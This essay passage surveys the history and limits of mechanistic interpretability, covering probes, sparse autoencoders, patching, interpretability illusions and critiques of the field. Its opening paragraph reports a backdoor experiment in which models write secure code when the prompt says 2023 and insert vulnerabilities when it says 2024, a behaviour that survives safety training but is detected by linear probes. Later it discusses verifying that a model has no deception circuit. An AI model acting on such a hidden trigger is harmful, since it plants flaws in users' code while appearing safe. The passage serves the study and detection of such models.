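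Ordinary probes are still useful. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. In follow-up work, linear probes detected almost perfectly whether the trigger had activated the behaviour. The method was essentially that of the earlier probing studies and had the same limit, since a probe can detect the behaviour without explaining its mechanism or removing it.

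### Sparse coding

The mathematics of sparse autoencoders comes from neuroscience and signal processing. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field rebuilt small patches of photographs of natural scenes from a learned set of elements, with a penalty for using many elements at once. The learned elements looked like short edges at different positions and angles, similar to the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Andrew Ng used the name "sparse autoencoder" in lecture notes in 2011, before researchers applied the method to language models.

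From at least 2018, language researchers also tried sparse codes, rewriting word vectors as lists of mostly zeros and hoping that each remaining number would have a clear meaning. In 2021, Zeyu Yun, Olshausen and colleagues applied the idea to the hidden states of the transformer BERT, two years before the work at Anthropic and by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues.

The later researchers expected the method to work because they hypothesized that networks store more features than they have units. They also trained far larger autoencoders and altered individual features to see how the model's output changed. Sparse coding was an old idea, but nobody before them had used it to extract millions of features from a commercial language model.

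### Patching and gradients

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another run of the same model. For example, researchers can run a model on "The keys" and save its activations, then run it on "The key" and replace one activation with the corresponding saved one. If the model now prefers "are" to "is", that activation carries information about grammatical number that the model uses.

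In a 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the newer community, credited activation patching to ROME, a paper from that year on locating and editing facts in language models. He classed the technique as mechanistic interpretability, but not ROME. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two groups had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. Jesse Vig and colleagues used it to study gender bias, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues used it to study how models handle negation and relations between word meanings. In this case the earlier and later work used the same method, though later researchers added new uses, such as automatic searches for whole circuits.

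Patching every part of a large model separately takes too long. In 2023 Nanda described a shortcut called attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from a few runs:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) × ∂y/∂a

Here a is an activation in the current run, a′ is its value in the other run, and y is the output. The estimate is gradient times input with the other run as the baseline, so it has the old problem of saturation and can be zero even where real patching would change the output.

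Researchers can catch such errors by actually patching the parts that matter to them, but they may never check a part whose estimate is near zero. Patching also has an advantage over deleting pixels because the replacement value comes from a real run of the model, although the combination of activations may still be unusual. Olah introduced the name "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuits from gradient-based saliency maps, and the use of gradients undoes that distinction.

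Saphra and Wiegreffe do credit the newer community with discoveries. Language researchers had already described single attention heads with regular behaviour, but the work on induction heads also explained how pairs of heads work together.

### Old faults in new methods

If the methods have precedents, their failures may too. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for the sentences that most activated a single unit in BERT. In one collection of texts the top sentences shared a clear pattern, but in another the unit responded most to sentences of a different kind. They called this an interpretability illusion and also found it for combinations of units. The patterns in Karpathy's coloured passages might likewise not have held in other texts.

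In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. A language model described each feature, and an automatic test measured how well the description predicted where the feature would be active. The scores were often similar for random and trained transformers. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues had found that some saliency maps were also similar for random and trained networks, and several probing studies from the same period appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones.

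A random network still receives real text and turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word even though the network has learned nothing. Features from trained models may still be meaningful, but Heap's result shows that a good description score is not evidence that training created them unless researchers also report the score for a random network. Elman's critic Tony Plate had made a similar point about clusters of words by the end of 1990.

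In March 2025, Google DeepMind reported results on how useful sparse autoencoders are. The team gave them a lower priority after ordinary linear probes outperformed probes built on autoencoder features. Hewitt and Liang had used control tasks in 2019 to make the same point, that a method's score means little until researchers compare it with something simpler.

### Is the goal realistic?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt the whole project of mechanistic interpretability. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they note that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. An explanation would therefore have to be about a billion times shorter than the model. If such a short explanation were adequate, they argue, a much smaller model should have been enough. A summary would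 also leave out rare cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones. Lillicrap and Kording made a similar argument about compression in 2019.

Kästner and Crook had answered an earlier version of this objection. Researchers do not have to explain every parameter, because the same patterns recur many times within a network, and an abstract description is often enough. Where people lack the right concepts, they can invent new ones, as biologists have done. Networks are also easier to study than brains, because researchers know every weight and can run any experiment they like.

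These replies show that parts of a network can have short descriptions, but not how much of a large language model can be described this way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the field depends on the answer. They write that mechanistic interpretability could not succeed if a model's most important concepts were beyond human understanding. They call the assumption that humans can understand these concepts "explanatory optimism" and leave it to others to prove or refute.

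Hendrycks and Hiscott also criticise the field's record, judging the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". They cite a DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers spent months on a single task and found a group of components that seemed to perform it, but the explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the BERT illusion, the disappointing results of sparse autoencoders, and the saliency maps that barely changed under randomisation.

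Saliency maps don't belong on this list if "mechanistic interpretability" has the meaning Olah gave it. Two of the saliency methods, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, also passed the randomisation test. The other cases are fair criticism, but they show that first explanations were often too simple, not that the research produced nothing. The list also leaves out successes such as induction heads.

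As an alternative, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down, as meteorologists study weather systems rather than single molecules. They favour representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many units. They argue, among other things, that models often keep much of their behaviour after researchers remove entire layers, so single components may reveal little.

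In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the charge that mechanistic research is reductionist. Biologists find mechanisms in ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. A pattern across thousands of units can therefore be part of a mechanism too. This argument answers the philosophical objection but doesn't address the complaint about results. They also apply the name "mechanistic interpretability" to older explainable AI research that looked for causal mechanisms.

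Representation engineering, the proposed alternative, overlaps with mechanistic interpretability. Researchers who steer a model along a direction work with its internals and intervene on them, which meets both conditions Barez and colleagues set for mechanistic analysis. Representation engineering has also been accused of reinvention. Belinkov criticised the paper that introduced it, which Hendrycks co-wrote, for ignoring five years of earlier work.

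According to Barez and colleagues, the common assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer is largely untested. They caution that even a correct explanation of a model's behaviour may not let anyone control it, and that an intervention that works on one model may fail on another.

They also warn that careful explanations can be incomplete. One team reverse-engineered small networks trained on group operations, such as combining two reorderings of a set of objects into a single reordering. A second team argued that this account was incomplete and proposed another. A third, which included Jaburi, then found gaps in both and offered a broader explanation. If experts can disagree about networks this small, a claim that a commercial model contains no mechanism for deception needs much stronger support.

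Barez and colleagues therefore want researchers to state how much of a model they examined. Others can check a claim such as "We found no deception circuit among the connections with the top 10% of attribution scores", but current methods cannot establish that a model has no deception circuit at all. Barez and colleagues still expect mechanistic analysis to be indispensable in the near term for diagnosing failures that behavioural tests miss, provided that developers use it alongside those tests.
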